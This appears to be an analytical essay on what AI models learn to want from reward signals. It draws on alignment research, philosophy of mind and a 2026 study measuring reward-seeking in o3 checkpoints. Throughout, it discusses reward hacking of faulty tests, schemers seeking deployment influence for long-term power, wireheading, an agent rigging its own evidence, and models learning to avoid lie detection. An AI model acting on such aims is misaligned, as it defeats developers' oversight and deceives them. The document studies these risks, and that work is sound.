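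Part of the disagreement is about what "reward function" means. Ringer and a reader discussed a model that earns a point for each letter e it writes and tries to write as many as it can. Ringer called it a maximiser of the letter e. The reader saw no difference between that and a maximiser of reward, since the reward function is the number of e's. Ringer had meant the piece of code that awards the points, whereas the reader didn't think a reward function should be tied to a piece of code, since different programs can compute the same function. If the model can change the code, maximising e's and maximising the code's output become different goals, because the model could get more points without writing more e's.

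### Does selection favour goals near reward?

Carlsmith agrees that the structure of training doesn't settle whether a model will want reward. He still thinks it natural to favour the hypothesis that a model learns a goal "in the vicinity of" reward on the episode, because such goals lead to highly rewarded behaviour, especially if the model understands its training. Developers can also find and remove goals that are easy to separate from reward. If a model is driven by curiosity, they can put it in situations where following its curiosity earns little reward, and the training updates will penalise it. Carlsmith calls this mundane adversarial training.

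Turner replies that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever goes along with it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. He adds that selecting for something doesn't guarantee a mind that aims at it, since evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people who mostly pursue other things.

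These arguments are compatible if "the vicinity" is wide enough. Adversarial training can remove a sorting model's preference for unusual algorithms, because developers can easily write tasks where such algorithms run out of time. To remove a desire for correct order, or for passing tests, they would need episodes where the reward does not match whether the output is correctly ordered or the tests pass, and the previous sections showed that such episodes can be rare or impossible. Carlsmith's argument rules out some readings but does not select one from those closest to the score.

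Variety in training might narrow the possible readings further. Suppose a model trains on a hundred kinds of task. A desire to sort names correctly helps with one of them, while a desire for high scores helps with all hundred, so updates from every kind of task can strengthen it. Turner accepts that a broad curriculum may strengthen reward-focused thinking in this way, though he notes that training still selects just as strongly for the rewarded activities. A desire to do what the request asks for would also help with all hundred. Variety is therefore stronger evidence against a large collection of narrow goals than for a desire for reward.

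Systematic grading errors give training more basis for favouring one reading over another. According to *Reward Function Design*, a penalty for lying looks the same in training as a penalty for getting caught lying. Suppose a grader catches 90% of lies and scores them −1, while the lies it misses score 1. Training then discourages the lies that get caught and reinforces the rest, so a model that avoids detection scores higher than one that avoids lying, at least on questions where an undetected lie scores higher than the truth. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who wrote these notes, expects capable AIs to learn to avoid detection. His argument covers reward functions that depend only on visible behaviour and its results, and he is looking for ones that also depend on what the AI is thinking.

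Training may also fail to reach the model that scores best. A reader of *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* objected that a model can have a very high reward while all the models with similar weights have low rewards. Because training moves in small steps, it might never reach such a model. Even if selection favours one reading over all the others, training could end with a different one because of where it started.

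### The last thing the agent saw

Byrnes makes a more specific prediction about what an agent will want, for a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet, which he calls brain-like AGI. It would learn a model of the world and, separately, a value function that estimates how good a plan is. It would keep adjusting the value function to predict reward.

In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes imagines that programmers connect an AI's reward to a button on a wall. A person presses the button a few times while the AI watches by video. Each press reliably comes just before the reward, so the value function assigns a high value to the sight of it, and the AI comes to want the person to press the button. Byrnes compares this to getting someone addicted to a drug.

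He then changes the example so that the programmers hide the button, pause the AI after it sends an email, score the email, and restart the AI with the reward already delivered. The AI never sees a press, so it comes to value sending the email, which now feels satisfying the way food does to a hungry person. The scores could be the same in both cases, but the AI ends up wanting different things because of what it could see.

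Byrnes doesn't expect the first AI to want to short-circuit the wire behind the button just because it understands the wiring. The way a value function learns explains why. In a simplified version, each experience moves the estimate halfway towards the reward:

new value = old value + ½ × (reward − old value)

If the value of a press starts at 0 and each press brings a reward of 1, the estimates after the first three presses are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The AI has never shorted the wire, so the value of doing so is still 0, unless it resembles something the AI already values. The AI could predict that shorting the wire would bring reward and still assign it no value, just as someone can know exactly how a drug works without wanting any. If the AI shorted the wire once, that value would rise to 0.5 and the AI would be more likely to do it again.

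A character in Byrnes's *Self-dialogue* gives an example that suggests the opposite. A machine gives you a cookie whenever there is a wispy cloud overhead. You want the cookies rather than the clouds, and you would break into the machine to take them if you could do so safely. The difference may be that you taste the cookie after the cloud appears and closer to the reward, whereas the AI with the button perceives nothing between the press and the reward. If this is right, an agent comes to want the last reliable event it can perceive before the reward.

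The agent's desires also depend on how long it keeps learning. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that as learning continues, the value function matches the reward function more and more closely, including its errors. If programmers stop the updates early, the agent keeps desires that depend on what it happened to experience before then. The agent may also avoid some experiences on purpose, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. The coded reward function is therefore special because learning approaches it, as long as learning continues and the agent tries everything relevant.

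A language model that writes a sorting program is somewhat like the AI with the hidden button, because its score arrives after it has finished. If Byrnes's account carries over, the model should come to value what it can observe, such as a finished program or a public test that passes. But the comparison is loose, because the model's weights don't change while it works and it has no separate value function that compares plans.

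### Several motives can be equally fit

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioural selection model puts these considerations in one framework. It asks which "cognitive patterns" will drive an AI's behaviour after training, where a cognitive pattern can be a motive, a habit or anything else in the model that leads it to choose some actions over others. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains the approach with a causal graph. Each node is a possible outcome of the actions that a pattern chooses, and arrows lead from causes to effects. For the sorting model, one path through such a graph might be:

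correct program → tests pass → grader outputs 1 → high return → pattern has influence in deployment → long-term power

The most important node is the pattern's own influence in deployment. Patterns whose actions do more to bring that about during training are more likely to be the ones that survive. Mallen describes three families that do this as well as possible:

- Fitness-seekers want influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it in the graph, such as reward.
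- Schemers want something after it, such as long-term power, and seek influence as a means.
- Kludges are collections of motives from earlier in the graph, such as copying the answers to a faulty test and flattering the user, which together produce the behaviour that training selects.

If one way of behaving in training is best, all three families behave that way and earn the same rewards, so the difference between them must come from something other than reward. Mallen calls these other influences implicit priors. They include how easily the learning process finds a pattern and how well it keeps that pattern.

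A simplified calculation shows when the prior matters. Suppose two patterns compete, and each round of training multiplies their influence by w₁ and w₂. After n rounds,

odds = starting odds × (w₁ ÷ w₂)ⁿ

If kludges start out five times as influential as a desire for reward and both are equally fit (w₁ ÷ w₂ = 1), the odds stay at 5 to 1 in favor of kludges after any number of rounds. If kludges are 1% less fit, the odds after 500 rounds are 5 × 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 to 30. A small but steady difference in fitness can outweigh the prior, which determines the outcome only when the two are equally or almost equally fit. Real networks don't contain separate patterns that grow at fixed rates, so the numbers only illustrate the logic.

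Developers can sometimes create a tie on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they tell the model during training that it may do what they would normally call reward hacking. For example, they could ask it to match the expected answers even where those answers are wrong. A model whose goal is to help them would then put Émile last and receive a reward of 1. It would no longer be at a disadvantage to a model whose goal is to pass tests, and it would have no reason to misplace Émile when a later user asks only for a sorted list.

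In his essay on fitness-seekers for Redwood Research, Mallen argues that reward is not a special goal, even within the first family. The usual argument for expecting reward-seekers is that reward is a simple goal that applies to every task and needs no extra reasoning about distant aims. The same is true of return on an action and of influence in deployment. These also come later in the graph than reward, so training favours them when they diverge from reward.

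Clipping, used in some training methods, is one source of such divergence. It limits how far the probability of an action can change in one step, usually to about 20%. Suppose a return of 1 is enough to reach that limit and a return of 0 changes nothing. A model can choose between a certain return of 1 and a 10% chance of 20. The gamble has the higher expected return, at 2, but choosing it raises its probability by only 2% on average, compared with 20% for the certain option. Training would therefore favour a model that cared about its influence rather than one that maximised expected return. Mallen notes that a model could also adapt by caring about return only up to a limit.

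Mallen's argument weakens the claim that training aims at reward in particular. It is less useful for predicting which close correlate of reward a model will pursue, because in ordinary training these correlates nearly always occur together. Mallen expects real motives to be mixtures, and he thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all. He also expects AIs' motives to keep changing in deployment as they gain memory and communicate with one another, much as culture has shaped human motives since our ancestors evolved.

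### Could the simplest reading win?

If several motives fit the reward signal equally well, training might favor the simplest. In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, Carlsmith examines this idea as a possible reason to expect schemers, and many of his findings also apply to readings of reward.

One measure of simplicity is the length of the program needed to describe what a network does, which again depends on the programming language. In a database language, sorting names takes one short command, while describing the training system's stored score might take pages. In a language built for managing training runs, the stored score might be a single word. Theorists often set this problem aside because switching languages changes every length by at most a fixed amount, but Carlsmith doesn't know when that amount is small enough to ignore.

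Another measure is the number of parameters, or weights, that the network itself uses. It is less arbitrary, and Carlsmith finds it plausible that training favours economy here, because unused parameters are free to earn reward in other ways. He doubts that the savings from a simpler goal are large. Suppose a network with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes

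10¹⁰ ÷ 10⁴ = 10⁶ parameters

or a millionth of the network. Even that overstates the saving, because a capable model needs the concept of honesty anyway to understand the world. The relevant cost is the extra cost of using a concept it already has as a goal. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, a label of 50 binary digits is enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per digit, choosing the goal with the shortest label saves about 50 parameters at most, which is one twenty-billionth of the network.

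A sorting model that understands its training already has concepts of alphabetical order, passing tests and stored scores. By Carlsmith's reasoning, simplicity would therefore give little reason to expect the model to adopt one of these as its goal rather than another. He calls his estimates of simplicity uncertain because nobody knows how networks turn a concept into a goal.

If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, simplicity alone would also predict that a model trained to collect gold coins ends up with that goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of this prediction. One could reply that concepts that matter during training become easier to adopt as goals, but that would favour both the specified goal and reward, since both matter throughout training.

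The amount of reasoning each goal requires may separate the readings better. Carlsmith counts extra reasoning against schemers, which have to work out that doing well in training serves their distant aims. By the same logic, a model that wants a 1 in the records has to work out that a correct program will produce one, while a model that wants the names in order can skip that step. The second model's advantage is modest, though, because the first can learn the conclusion once and act on it without repeating the reasoning.

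### What kind of privilege is left

The designers use their intention to decide which tests to repair and when to say that a model has failed, but that intention isn't part of the training system. We can single out the specified goal only after we say where the reward process begins. Facts about the file, the test writers or the users then determine the goal, but the code doesn't specify that starting point.

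Selection and simplicity can at most make some readings more likely than others for a particular network, method and set of tasks, and researchers could measure how much more likely. The reading may even vary within one model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* suggests that a model might rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat, and reason explicitly about graders in tasks that resemble its training. Even a reading that almost every trained model adopted would be correct only as a description of those models. If they all put Émile last, the developers would still need to fix the faulty test.

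## Is reward the thing wanted, or evidence about it?

When the grader outputs a 1, the developers take it as evidence that a program sorts names correctly. They don't want the 1 for its own sake, and once they find the faulty test, they stop trusting the scores it gave. An AI could in principle treat its reward the same way, as evidence about something else it wants.

The philosopher de Font-Reaulx argues in *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) that people and animals treat reward as evidence about what they want. In a forum comment posted as paul dfr, he names the two readings. On the constitutive reading, which he takes to be the textbook one, the agent maximises the reward signal itself. On the evidential reading, the agent maximises some other quantity, and the signal is evidence about how much of it an action brings.

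### Two jobs for one number

Many neuroscientists model motivation as reinforcement learning, which raises the question of what in a brain corresponds to the reward function. De Font-Reaulx thinks it has to meet a functional demand and a normative one. It must supply the signals that update an agent's expectations, so it should be simple enough for innate mechanisms to produce. It must also be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

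Temporal-difference learning, a standard way to update expectations, uses one number for both jobs. Leaving out discounting, the rule is

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)
new V(s) = V(s) + δ

V(s) is the agent's estimate of the reward to come from state s, r is the reward it receives on moving to s′, and δ is its surprise. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound and then receives cheese, with a reward of 1. If both values start at 0, δ is 1 and the value of the sound rises to 1. Here r drives the update to V, which is itself an estimate of total future reward.

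Nativism is the view that r in animals consists of innate signals triggered by food, sex or bodily harm. These signals are simple enough to drive learning. But nativism implies that people pursue science and love only to get more of these signals, and that the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. De Font-Reaulx objects that we regard such behaviour, like compulsive doomscrolling, as pathological, and that we can resist it on reflection.

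The rival goal-based view identifies reward with achieving the goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing their children flourish. But people seem to acquire goals by learning, and learning needs the standard of success that the goals were supposed to provide. De Font-Reaulx adds that a wish to prove the Goldbach conjecture plays a very different role in a mind from the taste of calories.

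Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, meets the same regress when he asks how an AI could learn its final values, the things it wants for their own sake. To learn a value, a system has to adjust it by some measure of success, and that measure then looks like its real final value. His solution, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a goal that is fixed but mysterious to the agent. For example, an AI might want to realise whatever values someone has described in a sealed envelope. As it learns about the person who wrote them, it revises its beliefs about the goal without changing the goal itself.

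In a view called evidentialism, de Font-Reaulx proposes that minds represent and pursue a quantity he calls basic value, and that reward signals are evidence about it. He compares this to seeing depth, in which signals at the retina update the viewer's estimate of an object's distance. Other evidence can update estimates of value too. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before any new reward signal arrives.

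This needn't commit him to the existence of objective value. He imagines Kurt, who optimises for holiness. Kurt's estimates of how holy things are can explain everything he does, even if nothing is holy. In his dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, de Font-Reaulx puts the agent's side more strongly, saying that rational agents no more determine the value of an option than they determine its weight.

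### When the signal can teach the right values

The formal version adds a hidden parameter, θ, to the usual model of an agent in an environment. θ fixes the basic value uθ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and arriving in s′. The agent never observes the true setting, θ\*. It receives an observation o after each step and revises its belief b about θ by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old b(θ)

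The standard model is the special case in which the observation always equals the basic value and the agent knows this. In the wider model, the agent's beliefs settle on θ\* if it has an accurate account of how value produces signals and the evidence isn't systematically misleading.

An agent doesn't have to do this Bayesian calculation to end up with the right values. De Font-Reaulx points out that it can feed o into the ordinary temporal-difference rule in place of r. A sufficient condition for this to work is that the signal is right on average for every step:

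E[o | s, a, s′] = uθ\*(s, a, s′)

Suppose a plate of lentils has a basic value of 1, and eating it produces signals of 0.5 and 1.5 equally often. An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each meal, tries each one repeatedly, and makes smaller and smaller adjustments will end up valuing lentils at 1, because the errors cancel.

His example of failure is an agent whose θ\* favours healthy eating but whose signal tracks sugar. Suppose a doughnut has a basic value of 0.2 and an average signal of 1, while lentils have a basic value of 1 and an average signal of 0.2. The learned values still settle, but at 1 for the doughnut and 0.2 for the lentils, and further meals only make them more stable. Some biases do less harm. If every signal were 0.3 too high, the agent would overvalue both meals but still choose the lentils.

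### What does an interpretation add to the code?

The convergence result supports the distinction but also creates a difficulty for it. If the same update rule works on either reading, a programmer could switch from calling the reward constitutive to calling it evidential without changing the code.

In the comments on *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes argued that the reward function is whatever function occupies that slot in a learning algorithm. He considers how the trained agent relates to it a computer science question, with an answer that varies by algorithm. He asked who was supposed to be interpreting the reward and why that would matter, since he cares about what code does when it runs. He also asked for an example of each kind of algorithm.

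De Font-Reaulx answered that ordinary temporal-difference learning is constitutive, meaning that it treats reward as the thing wanted. An evidential algorithm would instead maximise a hidden quantity, θ, and treat reward as a noisy measurement of it, r = θ + ε. He knew of no well-known algorithm that fitted this description exactly, though he thought some Bayesian methods could be adapted. His later convergence result makes it hard to maintain that temporal-difference learning is constitutive, because it uses the same learning rule under the evidential reading too.

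A Bayesian agent and a temporal-difference learner can produce the same estimates from the same rewards, in which case nobody could tell them apart by their estimates alone. Suppose the Bayesian agent starts with an estimate of 0 for the basic value of some activity, with a variance of 1, and believes that each signal equals that value plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. If it receives a signal of 2 twice, Bayes' rule gives an estimate of 1 after the first signal and 4/3 after the second. A temporal-difference learner that starts at 0 and uses step sizes of ½ and ⅓ computes 0 + ½(2 − 0) = 1 and then 1 + ⅓(2 − 1) = 4/3.

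Suppose both agents get a message stating that an engineer typed in the first signal by hand. The Bayesian agent can drop that signal and return to an estimate of 1. The other learner stores only the number 4/3, and nothing in its update rule connects the message to that number. So Byrnes is right that relabelling a program's reward changes nothing. The evidential reading describes a real difference only when a program represents the hidden quantity separately and models where its signals come from.

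The forum post *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* makes a related distinction between learning and learning about. A system learns if its behaviour adapts to its environment, but it learns about the environment only if it has a representation of it that it tries to make accurate. Policy-gradient training is learning in the weaker sense, because its updates don't require the model to believe anything about what a reward of 1 measures. A model could still acquire such beliefs from its pretraining text, but the training rule wouldn't be what made the reward evidence for the model.

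### Would such an agent leave its reward alone?

De Font-Reaulx claims that a rational evidential agent wouldn't wirehead, because manufacturing its own reward would produce misleading evidence about what it wants. He compares the false signal to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source.

However, the agent has to know where the signal comes from. Suppose the Bayesian agent has a lever that sends a signal of 10. If it models the lever as one more activity whose signal equals its basic value plus noise, a single pull raises its estimate for lever-pulling from 0 to 5, and it keeps pulling because it believes this is worthwhile. If it knows that the lever produces a 10 whatever θ is, the signal is equally likely under every value of θ, so the estimate stays at 0. In both cases, the agent treats reward as evidence and reasons correctly from what it believes.

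Even an agent that understands the lever could have a reason to pull it, because high signals may be valuable in themselves under some setting of θ. Under that setting, a manufactured signal would not be misleading. The Bayesian argument about the box and the camera suggests that tampering can't refute this possibility, so to avoid wireheading the agent has to consider it very unlikely from the start. The claim that the agent won't wirehead therefore depends on its prior and its model of the signal's causes, and treating the signal as evidence doesn't provide either.

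The post *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* offers a way to tell good signals from bad ones. If half of a television picture turns solid blue, viewers conclude that the set is faulty, because they know that televisions fail this way and that objects on screen seldom turn into blue rectangles. The post suggests that people reason the same way about a drug rush. They know that drugs interfere with reward, so they attribute the rush to the drug and don't change their beliefs about their values.

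A commenter objected that some people say the drug is awesome and plan to take it again. On this account, they differ from people who call it a hack in whether they like the thought of themselves pursuing the drug, perhaps for social reasons. The commenter also described someone who takes an allergy pill and grows more and more tired. At first the tiredness seems like an intrusion from the pill, but eventually the person thinks "screw getting my work done" and goes to bed, and the same signal has become what they want. If so, an agent's judgement that a signal is misleading may follow from what it already values, and can't serve as an independent check on those values.

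That people often refuse to wirehead also supports evidentialism less than it first appears to. Byrnes explains why people refuse addictive drugs without appealing to a hidden quantity. On his account, their learned values outweigh the reward function. In *Reward Function Design* he notes that people sometimes go further and change their reward to suit their values, as when an alcoholic takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An evidentialist could describe this as repairing a faulty instrument. The two explanations differ over what happens after the first dose. If people could fully discount a signal whose source they knew, informed users wouldn't become addicted, but some do. De Font-Reaulx could reply that illusions also persist, since two equal lines can still look unequal to someone who has measured them. But a similar pull in a machine would be concerning even if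 the machine had identified the signal as misleading.

An agent that leaves the signal alone might still interfere with the rest of its evidence. Petersen describes two temptations: wishful thinking, in which the agent adjusts its picture of the world to match its goals, and "thinkful wishing", in which it adjusts its goals to match the world, like the fox who decides that grapes out of reach must be sour. He cites *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes an agent that learns its utility function from reward. The paper finds that a standard version of this agent would steer its evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

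Suppose a household robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want a clean house, which it can achieve only 20% of, or a tidy-looking one, which it can achieve completely. It can ask the owner an honest question, or one worded so that the answer will always be "tidy". If it takes the answer at face value and scores each plan by the beliefs it will hold afterwards, the loaded question scores 1 and the honest question only 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6. A careful Bayesian would avoid this mistake, because an answer that was certain in advance carries no information and should leave the robot's beliefs at fifty-fifty. As with the lever, the robot stays honest only if it correctly models its own influence on the evidence.

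An agent that treats reward as uncertain evidence may also act more cautiously. In the paul dfr comment, de Font-Reaulx suggests it would hesitate over irreversible actions. Suppose an irreversible action has an 80% chance of being worth 1 and a 20% chance of being worth −2. Acting now is worth 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average. Waiting until the evidence shows which is true, and acting only in the good case, is worth 0.8 on average. The agent should wait if it expects informative evidence to arrive and the delay reduces the value by less than 0.4.

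### What makes an estimate of basic value correct?

De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and leaves open whether anything in the world makes an agent's estimates of it accurate. This account is enough to explain Kurt's case, but not to show that an AI that values passing tests has misread its reward.

*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* proposes that a person's values are real to the extent that we can summarise their reward signals as the output of one consistent valuation. Similarly, readers can be right or wrong about Harry Potter, even though he doesn't exist, because the books are much easier to summarise as the story of one boy than as unrelated sentences. The post accepts that whether human reward signals can be summarised this way is an empirical question, and that the answer might be no.

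A commenter tested the idea against the case of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it. We could say that the rats' values change, or that they always value a healthy balance in the body. Someone replied that we should choose whichever description summarises the rewards better, which may well be the one where their values stay constant.

The same standard gives an awkward result if we extend it to the sorting task. Suppose 30 of 1,000 tasks have faulty tests. If we describe the rewards as tracking correct order, we also have to list the 30 exceptions, which takes about 190 bits. But if all 30 faults come from the default comparison that puts É after Z, and no other test contains an accent, then "order the letters by their codes" describes every reward without exceptions. Under this compression standard, the developers' systematic mistake would count as part of what the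 AI should value, and only mistakes that follow no pattern would be left out.

### The frog and the grader

A signal can be evidence about many things. A 1 from the grader makes it more likely that the program is correct, that the tests passed and that a process ended with exit code 0. Which of these is the signal about? Philosophers of mind call this kind of question the distality problem, and their usual example is a frog that snaps at a small metal pellet. The frog made a mistake if its visual state was about a fly, but not if the state was about a small dark moving thing or the image on its retina.

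Petersen applies the problem to reward. He imagines a machine that gets reward when its cameras show huge piles of paperclips, and asks which cause of the reward signal determines what the signal represents. It could be a distal cause such as the designers' intentions, an intermediate one such as the paperclips, or a proximal one such as the digitised image.

Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Fred Dretske each developed a theory that settles the frog's case. None of them had this grader in mind, so applying their theories to it means extending them.

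Millikan, in *Biosemantics* (1989), determines what a state means by looking at the systems that use it. Snapping has helped frogs survive only when they swallowed food, so the state that triggers it is about food. The weight update uses the grader's 1, and it does the job its designers gave it only when correct programs get the 1s. On this theory, the 1 means that the program is correct, so the 1 for misplacing Émile is false. But the meaning then depends on the designers' purposes, so the signals of the two teams with identical code and different wishes would mean different things. The theory also gives a different result for a state inside the trained model, because training gives such a state its job, and training kept whatever passed the tests, including the faulty tests.

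Neander looks at what evolution selected the visual system to respond to. A frog's eye and brain respond to small dark moving things by way of retinal images. She takes the resulting state to be about the small dark moving thing rather than the retinal image, so a frog that swallows a pellet has seen correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. The grader responds to a match between a program's output and the expected answers by way of an exit code, so on her approach the 1 would be about the match. That rules out the exit code and the stored score as what the 1 is about. But it also makes the 1 for misplacing Émile accurate, so developers would have to explain what was wrong with it in other terms.

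Dretske's *Misrepresentation* (1986) gives learning a special role in determining what a creature's internal state means. As Petersen summarises him, if a creature has a fixed set of ways to detect flies, we can always say that its state means "one of these stimuli". If it can keep learning new ways, no fixed list covers them all, and what they have in common is the fly. A grader with a fixed file of tests is like the first creature, so Dretske's approach gives no reason to read the reward as meaning correctness rather than passing those tests. A grader that developers keep extending is closer to the second, but what all the future tests have in common might be users' approval.

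Daniel Dennett denies that there is an exact fact about what the frog's state means, and Petersen increasingly agrees. Both still think richer connections to the environment leave fewer plausible answers. If a frog also needs an infrared signal before it snaps, "dark moving spot" no longer explains its behaviour. A frog that moves to another pond when people pelt it with metal balls is more plausibly trying to catch flies.

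### Petersen's remedy

Petersen proposes basing reward on several senses at once, like the frog's extra senses. His paperclip machine would get reward for the right combination of the sight of paperclips, the feel of wire in its intake and the tinkling of clips landing on the pile. This would make it more plausible that the machine's goal is to make paperclips. He thinks evolution used roughly this method on people, who get separate rewards for eating, sex and caring for children. Together, these rewards lead people to reproduce enough, despite many opportunities to short-circuit them.

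The AI would need a rule for combining the signals, and the choice of rule matters. Petersen illustrates this with Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who had to choose between jobs at Columbia and Harvard. Suppose he scored the two jobs as follows.

| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Average with weights 5, 3, 2 | Average with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
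| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | 6.9 |

People agonise over how to weigh conflicting aims because they think one way would be better for them and they don't know which. Petersen takes this as a sign that they have a further, underspecified value, something like happiness, that the simpler ones blend into. An AI with conflicting rewards for smiles, laughter, reports of happiness and lack of coercion might likewise suspect that one phenomenon underlies most of these, and start to investigate it.

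He offers this as a bare outline and stresses that nobody knows how to carry it out. People normally work out a method by trial and error, but a first error with a superintelligent machine might leave no chance to try again. The argument about content has a further problem. In the reinforcement-learning version, the developers have to combine the signals into one number before the update, so a reading on which the AI wants that number fits the rewards just as well as before. Using several signals makes it harder to fake success at the sensors, but it does less to rule out readings on which the AI wants something closer to the update, where the signals have already merged.

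### Rules that fit every past case

Nelson Goodman, Saul Kripke and David Lewis dealt with a more general version of the problem, which arises from having only finitely many cases. They wrote about induction, meaning and reference, so applying their arguments to reward is again an extension.

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Goodman defines an object as "grue" if people examine it before some future date and it is green, or if they don't and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined later. A sorting model's goal could likewise be to put names in alphabetical order until 2030 and in reverse order after that, and no reward it received before 2030 would count against this reading. Goodman answers that we should generalize with terms that people have often used to generalize before, which he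 calls entrenched. "Alphabetical" is entrenched and the 2030 rule isn't. But people have also long spoken of passing tests and getting high scores, so entrenchment doesn't rule out the troublesome readings on which those are the model's goals. Entrenchment also depends on the history of a language, which a model trained on human text might inherit but a CoinRun agent can't, because its training includes no language.

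Kripke's version, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), casts doubt on whether there is any fact to find. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Your past answers fit both addition and "quaddition", which gives the same answers as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact about you makes it true that you meant addition. Your dispositions don't settle the question, because they include dispositions to make mistakes and concern what you would say, not what you ought to say. Simplicity doesn't help either, since it can only choose between hypotheses about a fact, and the sceptic denies there is one.

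Developers can examine a model's dispositions much more thoroughly than a person's, by running copies of it on lists it has never seen. But they would still have to decide whether a model that misplaces É is following a different rule or following the right rule badly, the same choice Armstrong and Mindermann found between a reward function and a planner. Kripke draws a solution from Wittgenstein that appeals to a community: we say that someone means addition when their answers agree with ours closely enough. For a reward signal, the correct order would then be whatever order the developers and users accept, so a 1 for misplacing Émile would be wrong because they would reject it. The drawback is that this standard lies wholly outside the AI and gives no answer where the community disagrees, as French and Swedish users do over accented letters.

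Lewis replies to both puzzles in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He holds that some properties are objectively more natural than others because they mark real similarities between things. He also holds that natural properties are easier to think and talk about. When our use of a word fits both green and grue, the word means green because green is more natural. Naturalness would likewise favor one reading of reward, regardless of the designers' wishes or a community's habits, and would exclude the 2030 rule.

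It is much less clear that naturalness would favour correct order over a stored score. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge, and other properties are less natural the longer it takes to define them in those terms. A 1 in a particular memory chip is a pattern of electric charge, whereas correct alphabetical order depends on centuries of human convention, and people's welfare might take even longer to define. So Lewis's standard could favour the reading that developers least want. But another training run might store its 1 in a different physical form, and a definition that covered all such forms would also be long.

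Besides naturalness, Lewis appeals to reasonableness. When a person's behaviour fits more than one set of desires, he thinks we should attribute the more reasonable set to them. We have some idea of which desires are reasonable for people because we know what people generally want. To apply this principle to a sorting model, we would first have to say what it is reasonable for such a model to want. Developers who answer "correct order" are relying on their own intentions again.

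## Which reading do trained models act on?

Developers can decide that a reward of 1 stands for names in the right order, but a model may still have learned to aim at something else. To find out what it aims at, experimenters need a situation that the model doesn't recognise as a test and where each reading would lead to a different action. OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published the most direct study so far in July 2026.

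### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that seeks its grader's approval should behave differently when its beliefs about the grader's preferences change. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour depends on these beliefs. Their "grader" can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor that watches a deployed model.

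Telling the model in its prompt what the grader rewards doesn't work well, because capable models are suspicious of such statements. In one transcript from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a model decides to follow users rather than the grader because it expects graders to reward that choice. Anyone who saw only its answer would conclude that it cared about users.

The researchers changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each set of beliefs, they generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals, that treat certain claims as facts. The documents describe what graders and people prefer but never show an AI acting on those preferences, so a model can't just copy behaviour from them.

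The claims concern harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a one-line comprehension or a longer for-loop. Suppose a model learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and starts writing more of them. It may be doing so to get the reward, or because it has inferred that users like comprehensions too. The researchers saw inferences of this kind. One model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

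To rule this out, the researchers gave the grader a rival and trained two copies of each model. Copy A learns that the grader rewards comprehensions and that users prefer for-loops. Copy B learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f stands for comprehensions and ¬f for for-loops. G is the grader and D is the rival, in this case users. R(G_f, D_¬f) is how often copy A writes comprehensions, and R(G_¬f, D_f) is how often copy B does. If copy A writes them in 70% of its programs and copy B in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. The gap would be 100 − 0 = 100 for a model that always followed the grader, 0 − 100 = −100 for one that always followed users, and 0 for one that ignored both.

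The researchers often report the gap in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), because large changes in the odds look small as percentages near 0% and 100%. Rises from 90% to 99% and from 50% to 59% are both nine percentage points, but the first multiplies the odds by 11 and the second by 1.4.

The method can separate some of the readings listed earlier. Another style choice is between single and double quotation marks, which doesn't affect whether a program works. A model that aimed only to write a correct program, or to pass unit tests, would have no reason to adopt the grader's preferred quotation marks.

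### The trend during o3's training

The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, copies saved at different points in training. All four came from reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's capabilities, before any safety training. Besides the grader and users, the documents described OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law on coding style. With three style choices, six pairings of these four authorities and two directions for each pairing, the researchers trained 3 × 6 × 2 = 36 copies of every checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

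On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints against every rival. The gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task involving a promise, but the evidence was mixed on standard programming exercises and a set of ethical dilemmas.

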